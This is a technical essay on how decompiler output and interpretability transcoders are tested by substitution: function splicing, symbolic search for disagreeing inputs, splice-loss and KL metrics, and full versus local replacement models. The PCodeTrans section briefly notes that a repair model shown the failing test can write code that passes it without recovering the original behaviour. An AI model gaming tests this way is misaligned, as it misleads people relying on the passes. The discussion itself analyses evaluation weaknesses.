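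Several of the same researchers later built a repair system on this method. *PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Hex-Rays' output, uses a language model to fix any compiler errors, and swaps each function into the original binary. It then runs the program's official test suite. A function fails if any test gives the wrong result, or if the program crashes, takes too long or triggers AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses.

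A failed test shows that the function is wrong but not where the error is. If AddressSanitizer has found nothing, PCodeTrans runs the failing test under a debugger, once with the original function and once with the replacement. Hex-Rays records which machine instruction each line of its output came from and which register or stack slot holds each variable. The recompiled version carries ordinary debugging information, so PCodeTrans can pause both runs at corresponding lines and compare the variables' values. It reports any line that only one run reached and any value that differs, and the language model uses this report to revise the code.

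In one case, Hex-Rays had declared a one-byte global variable as unsigned. The next line checked whether the variable was below zero, so the code inside the "if" could not run. The error caused no crash or invalid memory access, but the debugger showed that the original had entered the "if" and the replacement had not. The model fixed the error with a single type cast.

Cui and colleagues tested the system on Coreutils and Binutils, a set of tools for building and inspecting binaries. The last column below gives the share of programs in which every function passed. In a stripped binary, the names and other symbols have been removed.

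| Programs | Hex-Rays, functions | PCodeTrans, functions | PCodeTrans, whole programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coreutils | 65.98% | 99.55% | 81.5% |
| Coreutils, stripped | 55.34% | 96.84% | 25.9% |
| Binutils | 78.61% | 99.89% | 75.0% |
| Binutils, stripped | 73.03% | 98.38% | 25.0% |

The last figure in the table is doubtful. According to the same paper, only 16.7% of the stripped Binutils programs compiled in full, and a function has to compile before it can pass.

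These rates are very high, partly because Cui and colleagues count a function as correct if it compiles and no test reaches it. The results for Hex-Rays' unrepaired output suggest that this raises the rates. Of the functions that compiled, about 96% passed on the Coreutils and 98% on the Binutils, compared with 72% in DecompileBench, where the inputs reach every function. The programs and pass criteria also differ, so unreached functions may explain only part of the gap.

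PCodeTrans also uses the same test suite to guide repairs and to evaluate the result. With GPT-5.1 as the repair model, it fixed 245 of the 320 Coreutils functions that had compiled but failed a test, and 122 of 153 in Binutils. A model that sees the failing test can write code that passes it without recovering what the original does in general. The debugger makes this less likely because it steers the model towards the original's intermediate values. But PCodeTrans only traces functions that have failed, so it doesn't compare a function's intermediate steps with the original's once the function passes its tests.

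Cui and colleagues compare PCodeTrans's whole-program figure of 81.5% on the Coreutils with the 56% that Wong and colleagues achieved with DecLLM. This comparison also needs care, because DecLLM rebuilt each program from its decompiled source, whereas PCodeTrans replaces one function at a time in an otherwise original program. PCodeTrans therefore never runs all the decompiled functions together, and it relies on the original binary's stored data. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a standalone program would also need that data to be reconstructed correctly. Decompilers often split a single structure into separate variables, which can corrupt memory once the original layout is gone.

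### Searching for inputs that the tests missed

All of these methods depend on the inputs that someone happened to supply. Hu and colleagues built a system called SymDec to look for further inputs on which the original and the decompiled version disagree. Their motivating example is a function that checks whether a request stays inside a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size. A correct check could look like this:

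```c
int in_range(unsigned offset, unsigned length, unsigned capacity) {
    return offset <= capacity && length <= capacity - offset;
}
```

The decompiled version adds the two numbers first:

```c
int in_range(unsigned offset, unsigned length, unsigned capacity) {
    return offset + length <= capacity;
}
```

For a buffer with a capacity of 100, both versions accept a request for 10 bytes at offset 90 and reject one for 11 bytes at the same offset. They agree on every ordinary request, including those at the boundary.

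With an offset of 4,294,967,200 and a length of 96, the first version rejects the request because the offset is above 100. In the second version, the sum is 4,294,967,296, or 2^32, one more than the largest number that fits in 32 bits, so it wraps around to 0. Since 0 is below 100, the function accepts a request that starts more than four billion bytes past the end of the buffer.

Better test coverage would not reveal this, because the second version makes only one comparison and two ordinary tests can cover both outcomes. Random testing would probably not reveal it either. With the capacity fixed at 100 and the other two numbers chosen uniformly at random, the versions disagree on about one pair in 42 million.

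Symbolic execution finds the input by treating the function's arguments as unknowns and recording the conditions that lead to each result. For a capacity of 100, the original returns 0 if the offset is above 100. The decompiled version returns 1 if the offset plus the length, after wrapping, is at most 100. SymDec passes both conditions to a solver, a program that searches for an offset and a length that satisfy both. The numbers above are one solution. SymDec then runs both binaries on the solution to confirm that they differ, and gives the result to a language model that repairs the code.

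The opposite mistake would be just as serious. If the original contained the faulty check and the decompiler wrote the correct one, the code would pass the same tests, and a security analyst reading it would miss a real vulnerability.

Hu and colleagues tested SymDec on 120 functions, half from ExeBench and half from DecompileBench. They compiled each function for two processor types at four optimisation settings, which gave 960 tasks with ten tests each. The repair model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, started from Ghidra's output. It was given the results of the ten tests as it worked, so its pass rate is not comparable with those of systems that get a single attempt.

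To find out how much the ten tests missed, the researchers further tested the first version in each repair run that passed all ten. For 4.5% of these versions, symbolic search found an input that produced a different result from the original. Fuzzing found one for 2.4%. Both methods found differences more often in functions from DecompileBench (6.4% for symbolic search and 3.9% for fuzzing) than in those from ExeBench (2.4% and 0.9%).

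The figures below are for the final versions, after all repairs, and are averages over the two equal-sized halves of the test set.

| Outcome | Share of the 960 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Passed the ten tests, comparison finished, no difference found | 56.5% |
| Passed, comparison incomplete, no difference found so far | 16.4% |
| Passed, comparison ran out of time | 21.3% |
| Passed, but with a confirmed difference | 0.9% |
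| Passed, other outcome | 2.3% |
| Did not pass the ten tests | 2.8% |

By the usual definition, 97.2% of these tasks ended in re-executable code. The search finished without finding a difference for only 56.5%. Most of the others are probably correct, but the search did not determine whether they were.

For the same reason, 4.5% is a minimum for the versions SymDec checked. Many comparisons stopped early, and the unsearched parts may contain more differences. The rate could be higher for ordinary code, because Hu and colleagues selected functions that compile for both processors and that they could run in isolation on ten inputs. But some inputs SymDec finds may never occur in practice. If the rest of the program never passes an offset above 100, the faulty buffer check does no harm.

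The ten tests ran 81.8% of the lines in these functions and covered 74.7% of the branches. They covered 62.0% of branches in the DecompileBench functions and 87.3% in the ExeBench functions, which may help explain why the search found more differences in the DecompileBench functions. Inputs from symbolic execution covered 92.9% of branches overall. In the ExeBench experiment, searching for an hour per function instead of about a minute added little coverage.

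SymDec's counterexamples also helped with repair, though less clearly. Starting from code that failed at least one test, the model fixed everything in one attempt 93.3% of the time with the symbolic results and 90.1% with only the test results. Both figures are averages of three repetitions that varied by about two percentage points, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

### Effects that never reach the output

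Even a complete search over inputs can only find differences in the outputs that the test compares. SymDec checks the return value and any memory the function writes through its pointer arguments, which is more than most unit tests check. Hu and colleagues say that functions that depend on files, global state or multiple threads would need additional support.

Suppose price_at also added 1 to a global count of lookups. A decompiled version that left out only this would still pass any test of the return value. Function substitution would expose the omission only if the program later used the count during one of its tests.

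Errors on the heap, the memory that a program requests and releases as needed, can stay hidden in the same way. A function that fails to release its memory returns the right answer every time, but a server that calls it a million times a day eventually runs out of memory. Timing can also matter. A well-written password check takes the same time whether the first or last character is wrong, so an attacker can't learn anything from the delay. A decompiled version that stops at the first wrong character accepts and rejects the same passwords but loses this protection.

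A pass can also depend on the compiler. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, and compilers may assume that these operations never happen. The processor's instructions do not leave the same operations undefined. A decompiler can therefore translate each instruction faithfully and still produce C code whose behaviour changes with the compiler's settings.

For example, a binary might add 1 to a signed 32-bit number and check whether the result is smaller than before. This is true only for the largest such number, 2,147,483,647, which wraps around to −2,147,483,648. A literal translation would be:

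```c
int FUN_00101190(int param_1) {
    return param_1 + 1 < param_1;
}
```

Signed integer overflow is undefined in C, and at -O2 GCC assumes it never happens. Under that assumption, adding 1 never makes a number smaller, so GCC reduces the whole function to "return 0". Adding the flag -fwrapv makes signed integers wrap around, so the function returns 1 for 2,147,483,647, as the binary does. The same source code therefore passes a test with this largest number when compiled with -fwrapv and fails it otherwise. Tests with smaller numbers pass either way.

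Decompilers also introduce undefined behaviour that the original source did not have. In one of Cui and colleagues' cases, Hex-Rays split a 28-byte block on the stack into a 24-byte array and a separate 4-byte integer. The program then called a function that wrote all 28 bytes, starting at the array. The last four bytes reached the integer only if the compiler had placed it directly after the array. Its value was 16,893 in the original run and 0 in the recompiled version. AddressSanitizer did not report the overflow because it checked only the recompiled code, and the function that wrote past the end of the array was in the original binary.

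In another case, the decompiled code called a function without its one argument. The function still reads the register where that argument should be, and gets whatever earlier code left there. With some compiler settings this could happen to be the right value, and the tests would pass. Compiling the same source at several optimisation levels and running the tests each time would catch some of these accidental passes.

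## Splicing one transcoder into the network and measuring the loss

Function substitution swaps one function in a running program and leaves the rest alone. Interpretability researchers can do much the same with a network by splicing in a transcoder in place of a single MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this test for transcoders in 2024, adapting it from work on sparse autoencoders. It has four steps:

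1. Run the original network on a large sample of text and record its average next-token loss.
2. Run the same text again, but at one layer add the transcoder's output to the residual stream instead of the MLP's.
3. Let the remaining layers run with their original weights.
4. Record the new loss and subtract the old one.

In the notation of the first section, the splice changes one line of the computation, from next = mid + MLP(mid) to next = mid + TC(mid). The later layers keep their weights but receive a slightly different vector, and the difference may grow or shrink as it passes through them. The measured loss applies only to replacing that layer, since errors can compound when researchers replace several layers at once.

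### What the transcoder computes

A transcoder has two steps. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues used, they are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and z lists how active each feature is. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has one row of W_enc, which determines what the feature responds to, and one column of W_dec, which it adds to the output when active. The two b terms are constants. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 numbers, and the team gave z 32 times as many, or 24,576.

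Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise this quantity, averaged over many tokens:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the two outputs. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives the penalty more weight, which leaves fewer active features for a person to read but makes the transcoder fit the MLP less well. Any single loss figure therefore depends on the choice of λ, and Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders with different values of λ to show the trade-off.

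The team trained its transcoders on 60 million tokens of web text and ran the splice test on 3.2 million. On GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. The gap seemed to widen in the larger models, although the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. One Pythia-410M transcoder used an average of 44 of its 32,768 features per token, and the network had a loss of 3.35 nats with this transcoder in place.

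Neither term in the training formula involves the network's predictions, so the splice tests something this kind of transcoder was never trained on. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for example by keeping only the k most active features. Skip transcoders also add a term W_skip x, which handles the part of the MLP that behaves like a linear map. Some researchers now train on the network's predictions too, which makes the splice test less independent of training.

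### Four ways to score a splice

The simplest score is the *loss increase*, the spliced network's loss minus the original's. *Loss recovered* compares this increase with the increase caused by removing the layer altogether.

The other two scores compare the two networks' predictions directly. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions where both networks have the same most likely token, and top-1 error is the share where they differ. *KL divergence* compares the whole distribution. At each position, it is the sum over all possible tokens of the original network's probability times the logarithm of that probability divided by the spliced network's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

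Suppose that the next word in a text is "cat" and the networks consider three candidates:

| Next word | Original network | Spliced network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both networks give the correct word a probability of one half, so the loss does not increase. Both also rank "cat" first, so the top token is the same. But they give the other words different probabilities, so the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

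The loss increase can also hide disagreements because it is an average, so better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. It can even be negative. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that lowered a network's loss by 0.20 nats when spliced in, while two rival designs raised it by 0.10 and 0.11. The network with the lower loss predicts better, but it behaves differently from the original, which is a problem for someone who wants to learn how the original works, just as it would be if a decompiler silently fixed a bug.

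Top-1 agreement doesn't measure changes below first place, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change the top token. KL divergence avoids both problems, but it weights each token by the original model's probability, so outputs that the original almost never produces count for little. If a splice raised the probability of a dangerous output from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence at that position could be as low as 0.001 nats.

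### The choice of baseline

Loss recovered puts the loss increase on a scale from 0% (no better than removing the layer) to 100% (as good as the original):

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

Ablating a layer means removing its contribution. Researchers do this either by setting the layer's output to zero or by fixing it at its average over many tokens, and the choice can change the score considerably. Take a network with these losses:

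| What the layer adds to the residual stream | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| The MLP's output (original network) | 3.00 |
| The transcoder's output | 3.03 |
| The MLP's mean output on every token | 3.20 |
| Nothing | 3.60 |

Replacing the layer's output with zeros raises the loss by 0.60 nats, and the transcoder recovers 0.57 of that, or 95%. Replacing the output with its mean raises the loss by 0.20 nats, of which the same transcoder recovers 0.17, or 85%.

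Zeroing usually does more harm because it removes both the information that varies from token to token, which features are supposed to describe, and a constant that the later layers rely on. A transcoder can supply that constant through b_dec without using any features. In the example, a transcoder whose features never activated could still output the mean, which would score 67% against the zero baseline and 0% against the mean baseline. The mean is therefore the better baseline for testing the features, and Dunefsky and colleagues used it.

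A very damaging ablation can make almost any substitute look good. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a website that hosts interpretability data, gives figures for a sparse autoencoder that replaces the whole residual stream at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. The loss is 2.94 originally, 3.05 with the autoencoder and 12.44 with ablation, for a score of 0.99. But the network would also have a loss of 12.44 if it gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Against that baseline, a substitute that raised the loss by 0.95 nats would still score 0.90, although it would cut the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 60%.

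Replacing every MLP in a network can produce a similar distortion. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), a model that works on cell data had a loss of 2.48 originally, 4.63 with transcoders in place of all its MLPs, and 12.67 with the MLPs removed. The transcoders recovered 79% of the loss by the formula above, but the model's typical probability for the correct token fell to about an eighth of the original.

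Percentages measured against the mean baseline are hard to compare between layers. If fixing a layer at its mean raises the loss by only 0.04 nats, a transcoder that raises the loss by 0.03 nats recovers just 25%, even though the damage is no greater than in the example above. Readers therefore need the underlying losses to interpret the percentages.

### Why a close reconstruction can still raise the loss

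Researchers often report how closely a transcoder reproduces the MLP's output without running the rest of the network. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the mean output, so an FVU of zero is a perfect match.

A low FVU doesn't guarantee a small loss increase, because squared error weights every direction in the output equally, while some directions affect the later layers more than others. Suppose an MLP outputs the numbers 10 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. A substitute that outputs 10 and 0 has a squared error of 1 but loses all the information the later layers use. One that outputs 7 and 1 has a squared error of 9 but leaves the prediction unchanged.

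McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a related mismatch in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large open collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. Sparse autoencoders at three points in each layer had roughly the same FVU, but the loss increase was consistently higher for those on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers wrote, so the same fractional error does more damage there. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also found a mismatch, in which a pruned set of the MLP's own neurons, with a small trained correction, had a higher FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence.

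A few extreme tokens can also distort FVU. Language models often produce enormous vectors at the first position in a text. If one vector in 128 were a hundred times longer than the others, a substitute that reproduced only that vector and output zero everywhere else would have an FVU of about 1%. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists two FVUs, "total" and "content", for each of 44 released sparse autoencoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead discard any token whose vector is more than 20 times the average length at any layer, and almost all of these are first tokens. The published FVU is then more informative about ordinary text but does not cover the discarded positions.

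### Results for open transcoder suites

Three of the five open collections compared in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) include transcoders: Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. The newest, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of five models that range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind announced it in December 2025 as a tool for debugging model behaviour and auditing AI agents.

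McDougall and colleagues measured loss increases for their sparse autoencoders on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. For their transcoders, they instead reported the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Adding a skip connection lowered the FVU at a given number of active features, but this does not establish how much any of these transcoders changes Gemma's predictions.

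Shabalin and Piotrowski measured predictions for transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 and other open collections, but in whole replacement models rather than one layer at a time. KL divergence was higher for Gemma 3 than for Qwen and Llama models with similar numbers of active features. They link this to an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

Zhuo and colleagues likewise evaluated an open cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B using FVU, along with scores for the completeness of the circuits they traced. Its average FVU was 27%, with 360 active features per token across 36 layers. In a comparison version with ten features per layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Those middle layers look weakest, but only splicing the transcoder into the model could show whether the unexplained variance affects the output.

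### Training on the predictions as well

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to the effect on predictions, one solution is to train on the predictions directly. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their models in a short final stage of training. They spliced the substitute into the network and minimised a weighted combination of the reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original network's.

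In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained on reasoning transcripts, to learn what changes inside a model when it learns to reason at length. Their transcoders, called adapters, model only the difference between the two models. At each of 28 layers, they added the adapter's output to the output of the base model's MLP, aiming for the sum to match the output of the reasoning model's MLP.

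The training objective had four parts. Three penalised differences in the final predictions, differences in the residual stream after each layer, and feature activity. The fourth, the bridging loss, penalised KL divergence from the reasoning model's own predictions when the two networks were combined. For each layer, one combination used the reasoning model up to that point and the rebuilt model from there on, and another did the reverse.

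To test the adapters, Hu, Ward and colleagues replaced only the first few layers of the reasoning model, only the last few, or a single layer. Every partial replacement gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all the layers. When they trained adapters without the bridging loss, KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. The reconstruction error stayed low, so a researcher who checked only that error would have missed the problem. A likely reason for the rise is that adapters trained only as a group can learn to correct one another's errors, and an adapter placed among original layers no longer has those corrections.

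With all the layers replaced and the bridging loss included, the team measured top-1 error on 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written:

| Network | Top-1 error against the reasoning model |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features per layer on average | 13.6% |
| Adapters, 10 active features per layer on average | 9.2% |
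| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs, fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The 90.8% agreement rate is best compared with a baseline, because the base model already agrees on 60.8% of tokens, many of which are easy to predict. The hybrid in the second row is a fairer baseline, since it has the reasoning model's attention layers and differs from that model only in its MLPs. The last row is an estimate of how well any method could do with the same training data, which came from a different model and was much smaller than the set used to train the reasoning model. The best adapters come within 0.7 percentage points of this estimate, so their sparsity probably causes little of the remaining error.

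The rebuilt models also wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's on mathematics and science tests, from around 4,000 tokens on one test to 13,000 on another. But they typically recovered only 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. The directly fine-tuned model had a similar shortfall.

### From single tokens to generated text

Loss, KL divergence and top-1 agreement all score one token at a time. Before each prediction, the network receives the true text up to that point, even if its previous prediction was wrong. When a network generates text, it receives its own earlier output instead, so one different token can change all the text after it.

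Small disagreements add up quickly. Suppose that two networks always write their most likely token and agree 98% of the time, independently at each position. The chance that they write the same 32 tokens is 0.98³², or about 52%. With 95% agreement, it is 19%. Real disagreements are not independent, but two networks with a high top-1 agreement score can still be much less likely to write the same paragraph.

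In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) measured this loss while testing the Mixture of Decoders, an alternative to transcoders. A transcoder builds its output from a few fixed vectors, one for each active feature. A Mixture of Decoders first computes an ordinary hidden layer of the same size as the original MLP's, with no limit on how many units are active. It then selects a few of its tens of thousands of "experts", each of which transforms that whole layer. Each active expert therefore has much more capacity to imitate the MLP than a transcoder feature does, but it is also more complicated to interpret than a single vector.

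In the single-layer splice test on four models of up to 3 billion parameters, the Mixture of Decoders gave a lower loss at every level of sparsity than transcoders and skip transcoders with similar numbers of parameters. Its normalised reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller.

For the generation test, Oldfield and colleagues took the first four words of 512 web texts and had Pythia-410M and GPT-2 continue each one for 32 tokens. They repeated this with a substitute in place of one MLP layer and counted how many continuations were still identical to the original model's after each token. The continuations stayed identical for far longer with the Mixture of Decoders than with the transcoders.

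The paper also prints the openings of the first eight continuations. With Pythia-410M, the Mixture of Decoders matched the original model's opening in seven cases and the transcoder in three. With GPT-2, the Mixture of Decoders matched it in four cases and the transcoder in none. Eight examples are too few to give a reliable rate. In one failure, the original Pythia model wrote that British Columbia "takes in $1.5 billion" from selling oil and gas reserves, while the version with a transcoder wrote that it "takes in the world".

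Exact matching is a harsh standard, because a continuation fails even if the first different word is a harmless synonym, and the result doesn't separate such changes from serious ones. One prompt described a governor of Virginia as a Democrat, and GPT-2 followed the name with "(D)". With the transcoder in place, it wrote "(R)" instead. This single-token error would barely change an average over millions of tokens.

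## Replacing every MLP layer at once

Replacing a single MLP layer with a transcoder is enough to test that transcoder, but following a computation from the prompt to the prediction requires features in place of every MLP layer. Running the network with every MLP layer replaced is a much harder test, because errors that hardly matter in one layer can build up over many.

### The cross-layer transcoder

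The simplest approach is to train an ordinary transcoder for each layer and use them all together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this can produce long chains of features that have the same function. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a network has to keep amplifying information to stop later additions from swamping it.

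A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace the chain with a single feature, because its features also write to later layers. For layer ℓ it computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at that layer, and a(ℓ) is the vector of the layer's feature activations. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction of the MLP's true output, y(ℓ). At layer 3, for example, the prediction is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3, with a separate decoder matrix for each of those layers. Ameisen and colleagues worked mainly with an 18-layer model in which 17 layers have an MLP. Their CLT therefore needed 153 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders would need 17.

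Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction error = ‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖² + ‖ŷ(2) − y(2)‖² + …

sparsity penalty = λ × the sum over all features of tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a)

In the penalty, a is a feature's activity and w is its decoder weights for all layers, joined into one vector. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. Multiplying a by the length of w prevents training from lowering the penalty just by halving every activity and doubling every decoder weight, which would leave the output unchanged.

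The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The team also trained a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. This CLT had 235 features active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### How small errors compound

To build the full replacement model, researchers add the CLT's prediction to the residual stream at every layer in place of the MLP's output. The attention layers keep their original weights and run on the modified stream.

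The CLT's features were trained on residual streams from the original network. In the replacement model, features after the first layer read a stream that earlier errors have already altered, which training did not prepare them for.

A toy network with three layers shows the effect. Its residual stream is a single number that starts at 10. Each MLP adds half of its input to the stream, which grows to 15, then 22.5, then 33.75. Each substitute adds 45% of its input, which is 10% less than the MLP would add for the same input.

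*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to run the test, and they give different answers here:

| Test | What each substitute reads | Final value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | – | 33.75 |
| Single-layer: one substitute, two original MLPs | The original stream | 32.63 |
| Clean-input: three substitutes | The original stream, recorded in advance | 31.38 |
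| Error-propagating: three substitutes | The stream that the earlier substitutes produced | 30.49 |

The error in the last row is almost three times that of a single splice. If the substitute reproduced each MLP exactly, all three tests would give 33.75. A full replacement model corresponds to the last row, so neither a good single-layer result nor a low training error predicts how well the full model will do.

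Thresholds can make the damage more abrupt. Suppose the third layer has a feature that activates only when the stream is above 22. The original stream reaches 22.5 there and the altered one only 21.0, so the feature switches off completely. Real errors, however, point in many different directions and may partly cancel.

Training the whole rebuilt network together can also limit the accumulation of errors. Hu, Ward and colleagues trained their adapters partly on the final predictions and concluded that internal errors did not accumulate beyond what was already visible in the output. But their adapters had an easier task, since they modelled only the difference between two related networks.

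### The 50% figure

When the largest CLT replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. Smaller CLTs, per-layer transcoders, and a version of the network that kept only its most active neurons all preserved it less often.

The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a large open collection of text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only target tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" tokens.

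This filter removes two groups of tokens, with opposite effects on the agreement rate. Leaving out tokens that the model predicts with great confidence, such as the second half of a famous name, lowers the rate because they are easy to match. Leaving out tokens that the model gets wrong probably raises it, because the model's top predictions for them are often nearly tied and so hard to match. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%, and the 50% figure is not comparable with top-1 agreement measured on every token.

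*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, omits the filter and gives the result as about 50% of prompts from the Pile. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and got 59% "token accuracy" with 79 features active per token. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes this as consistent with Anthropic's result. The comparison is fair as a rough check, but the two networks differ greatly, and the tokens tested may differ too.

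Even judged only by whether the answers match, 50% is a limited success. If someone picks one of these prompts at random and studies the replacement model to learn why the original gave its answer, there is an even chance that the replacement gives a different answer.

### Full replacement in image models

Later studies of models that process images report better-looking results, but they replace less of the network or ask less of it.

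In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image from a written prompt by removing noise in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process the image and the text with separate MLPs. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each of the two MLPs in 16 of these blocks, and installed all 32 without freezing attention or normalisation and without correcting for the transcoders' errors. On 512 prompts, the images kept their overall composition but lost fine detail.

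This is a real test of the transcoders, since nothing makes up for what they miss. But the other 41 of FLUX's 57 blocks ran unchanged, and those later blocks may have corrected some of the errors. Matching composition is also a looser standard than matching an exact token, and there is no obvious way to convert between the two.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested CLTs in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One version, ViT-B/32, cuts each image into 49 patches and processes them as tokens, along with a "class token" whose final vector summarizes the whole image. The researchers classified each image by comparing this vector with the vectors for the possible labels.

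They trained the CLTs on the original network's activations, then replaced the MLPs in a growing range of layers without correcting the errors that passed from each layer to the next. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, for the CLT that keeps the 128 most active features. The original network scored 61.65%.

| Layers replaced, out of 0–11 | Class token only | All tokens |
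| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–11 | 61.39% | 61.20% |
| 7–11 | 61.86% | 62.08% |
| 3–11 | 61.69% | 54.84% |
| 0–11 | 61.74% | 51.12% |

The right-hand column shows errors compounding. The CLT explained about 91% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs on average, and replacing the last five layers did not reduce accuracy, but replacing all twelve lowered it by more than ten percentage points. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, accuracy fell from 80.42% to 68.90%. With per-layer transcoders, accuracy fell slightly less on both datasets, to 53.89% and 70.10%, so the advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for CLTs did not appear here.

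The apparently perfect pass in the middle column came from a mostly original network. At every layer, 49 of the 50 tokens still went through the original MLPs, and the class token could get information from those tokens through attention.

Accuracy is also a loose measure of agreement, because the original and the replacement could each classify 61.7% of the images correctly but get different images right. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained a separate CLT for each image collection and tested it on the same collection, whereas Ameisen and colleagues needed one CLT to handle varied text.

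### Adding the missing part back

Since the full replacement model so often gives a different answer, Ameisen and colleagues do not use it to explain individual predictions. They build a local replacement model, which works for one prompt only. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt. At every layer and token position, record the MLP's output, the attention pattern (how much each position draws from each earlier one) and the number by which the network divides each vector to normalise it.
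2. Feed the recorded residual streams to the CLT and note its predictions.
3. Subtract each prediction from the MLP's recorded output. The difference is the error term for that layer and position.
4. Assemble a new network in which the CLT plus the stored error terms take the place of the MLPs, and the recorded attention patterns and normalising numbers stay fixed.

On that prompt, the new network reproduces the original at every layer. The first MLP's replacement receives the original input and outputs

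ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

which is what the MLP itself would have produced. The next layer therefore receives its original input as well, and the same argument applies all the way up to the prediction.

The match is exact even when ŷ is far from y, because the error term makes up the difference. If the true output is 10, the error term is 1 when the CLT predicts 9, and 10 when the CLT predicts 0 on every input. The match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the network well. The match doesn't even require running the transcoders, and when Mazur and colleagues trace the contributions to a feature, their local replacement model skips them and returns the recorded MLP outputs.

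In practice, "exact" means up to rounding. Mazur and colleagues substituted a local replacement model at one of FLUX's four denoising steps, then compared the finished image with the original, both in compressed numerical form. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 1.000 when the substitution was at the last step. It was 0.985 when the substitution was at the first, because the remaining steps amplified tiny rounding differences between the two versions.

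A decompiler could achieve an equally uninformative pass. Where it failed to recover a function, it could write C code that calls the original machine code:

```c
int total(int *prices, int count) {
    int (*original)(int *, int) = (int (*)(int *, int))0x00101129;
    return original(prices, count);
}
```

This version of the price function would compile and pass every test if the original binary were loaded at the right address, but a reader would learn nothing from it about how the total is calculated.

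Error terms are more restrictive than such a call, because they are constants. The original machine code gives the right total for any list. An error term is closer to this:

```c
int total(int *prices, int count) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i < count; i++) sum += prices[i];
    return sum + 3;
}
```

The loop wrongly skips the first price, but the function adds 3 at the end, so it returns the right total, 12, for the list 3, 4, 5. It also returns 12 for the list 10, 4, 5, when the right total is 19. A local replacement model's error terms likewise fit only one prompt, so every new prompt needs new ones.

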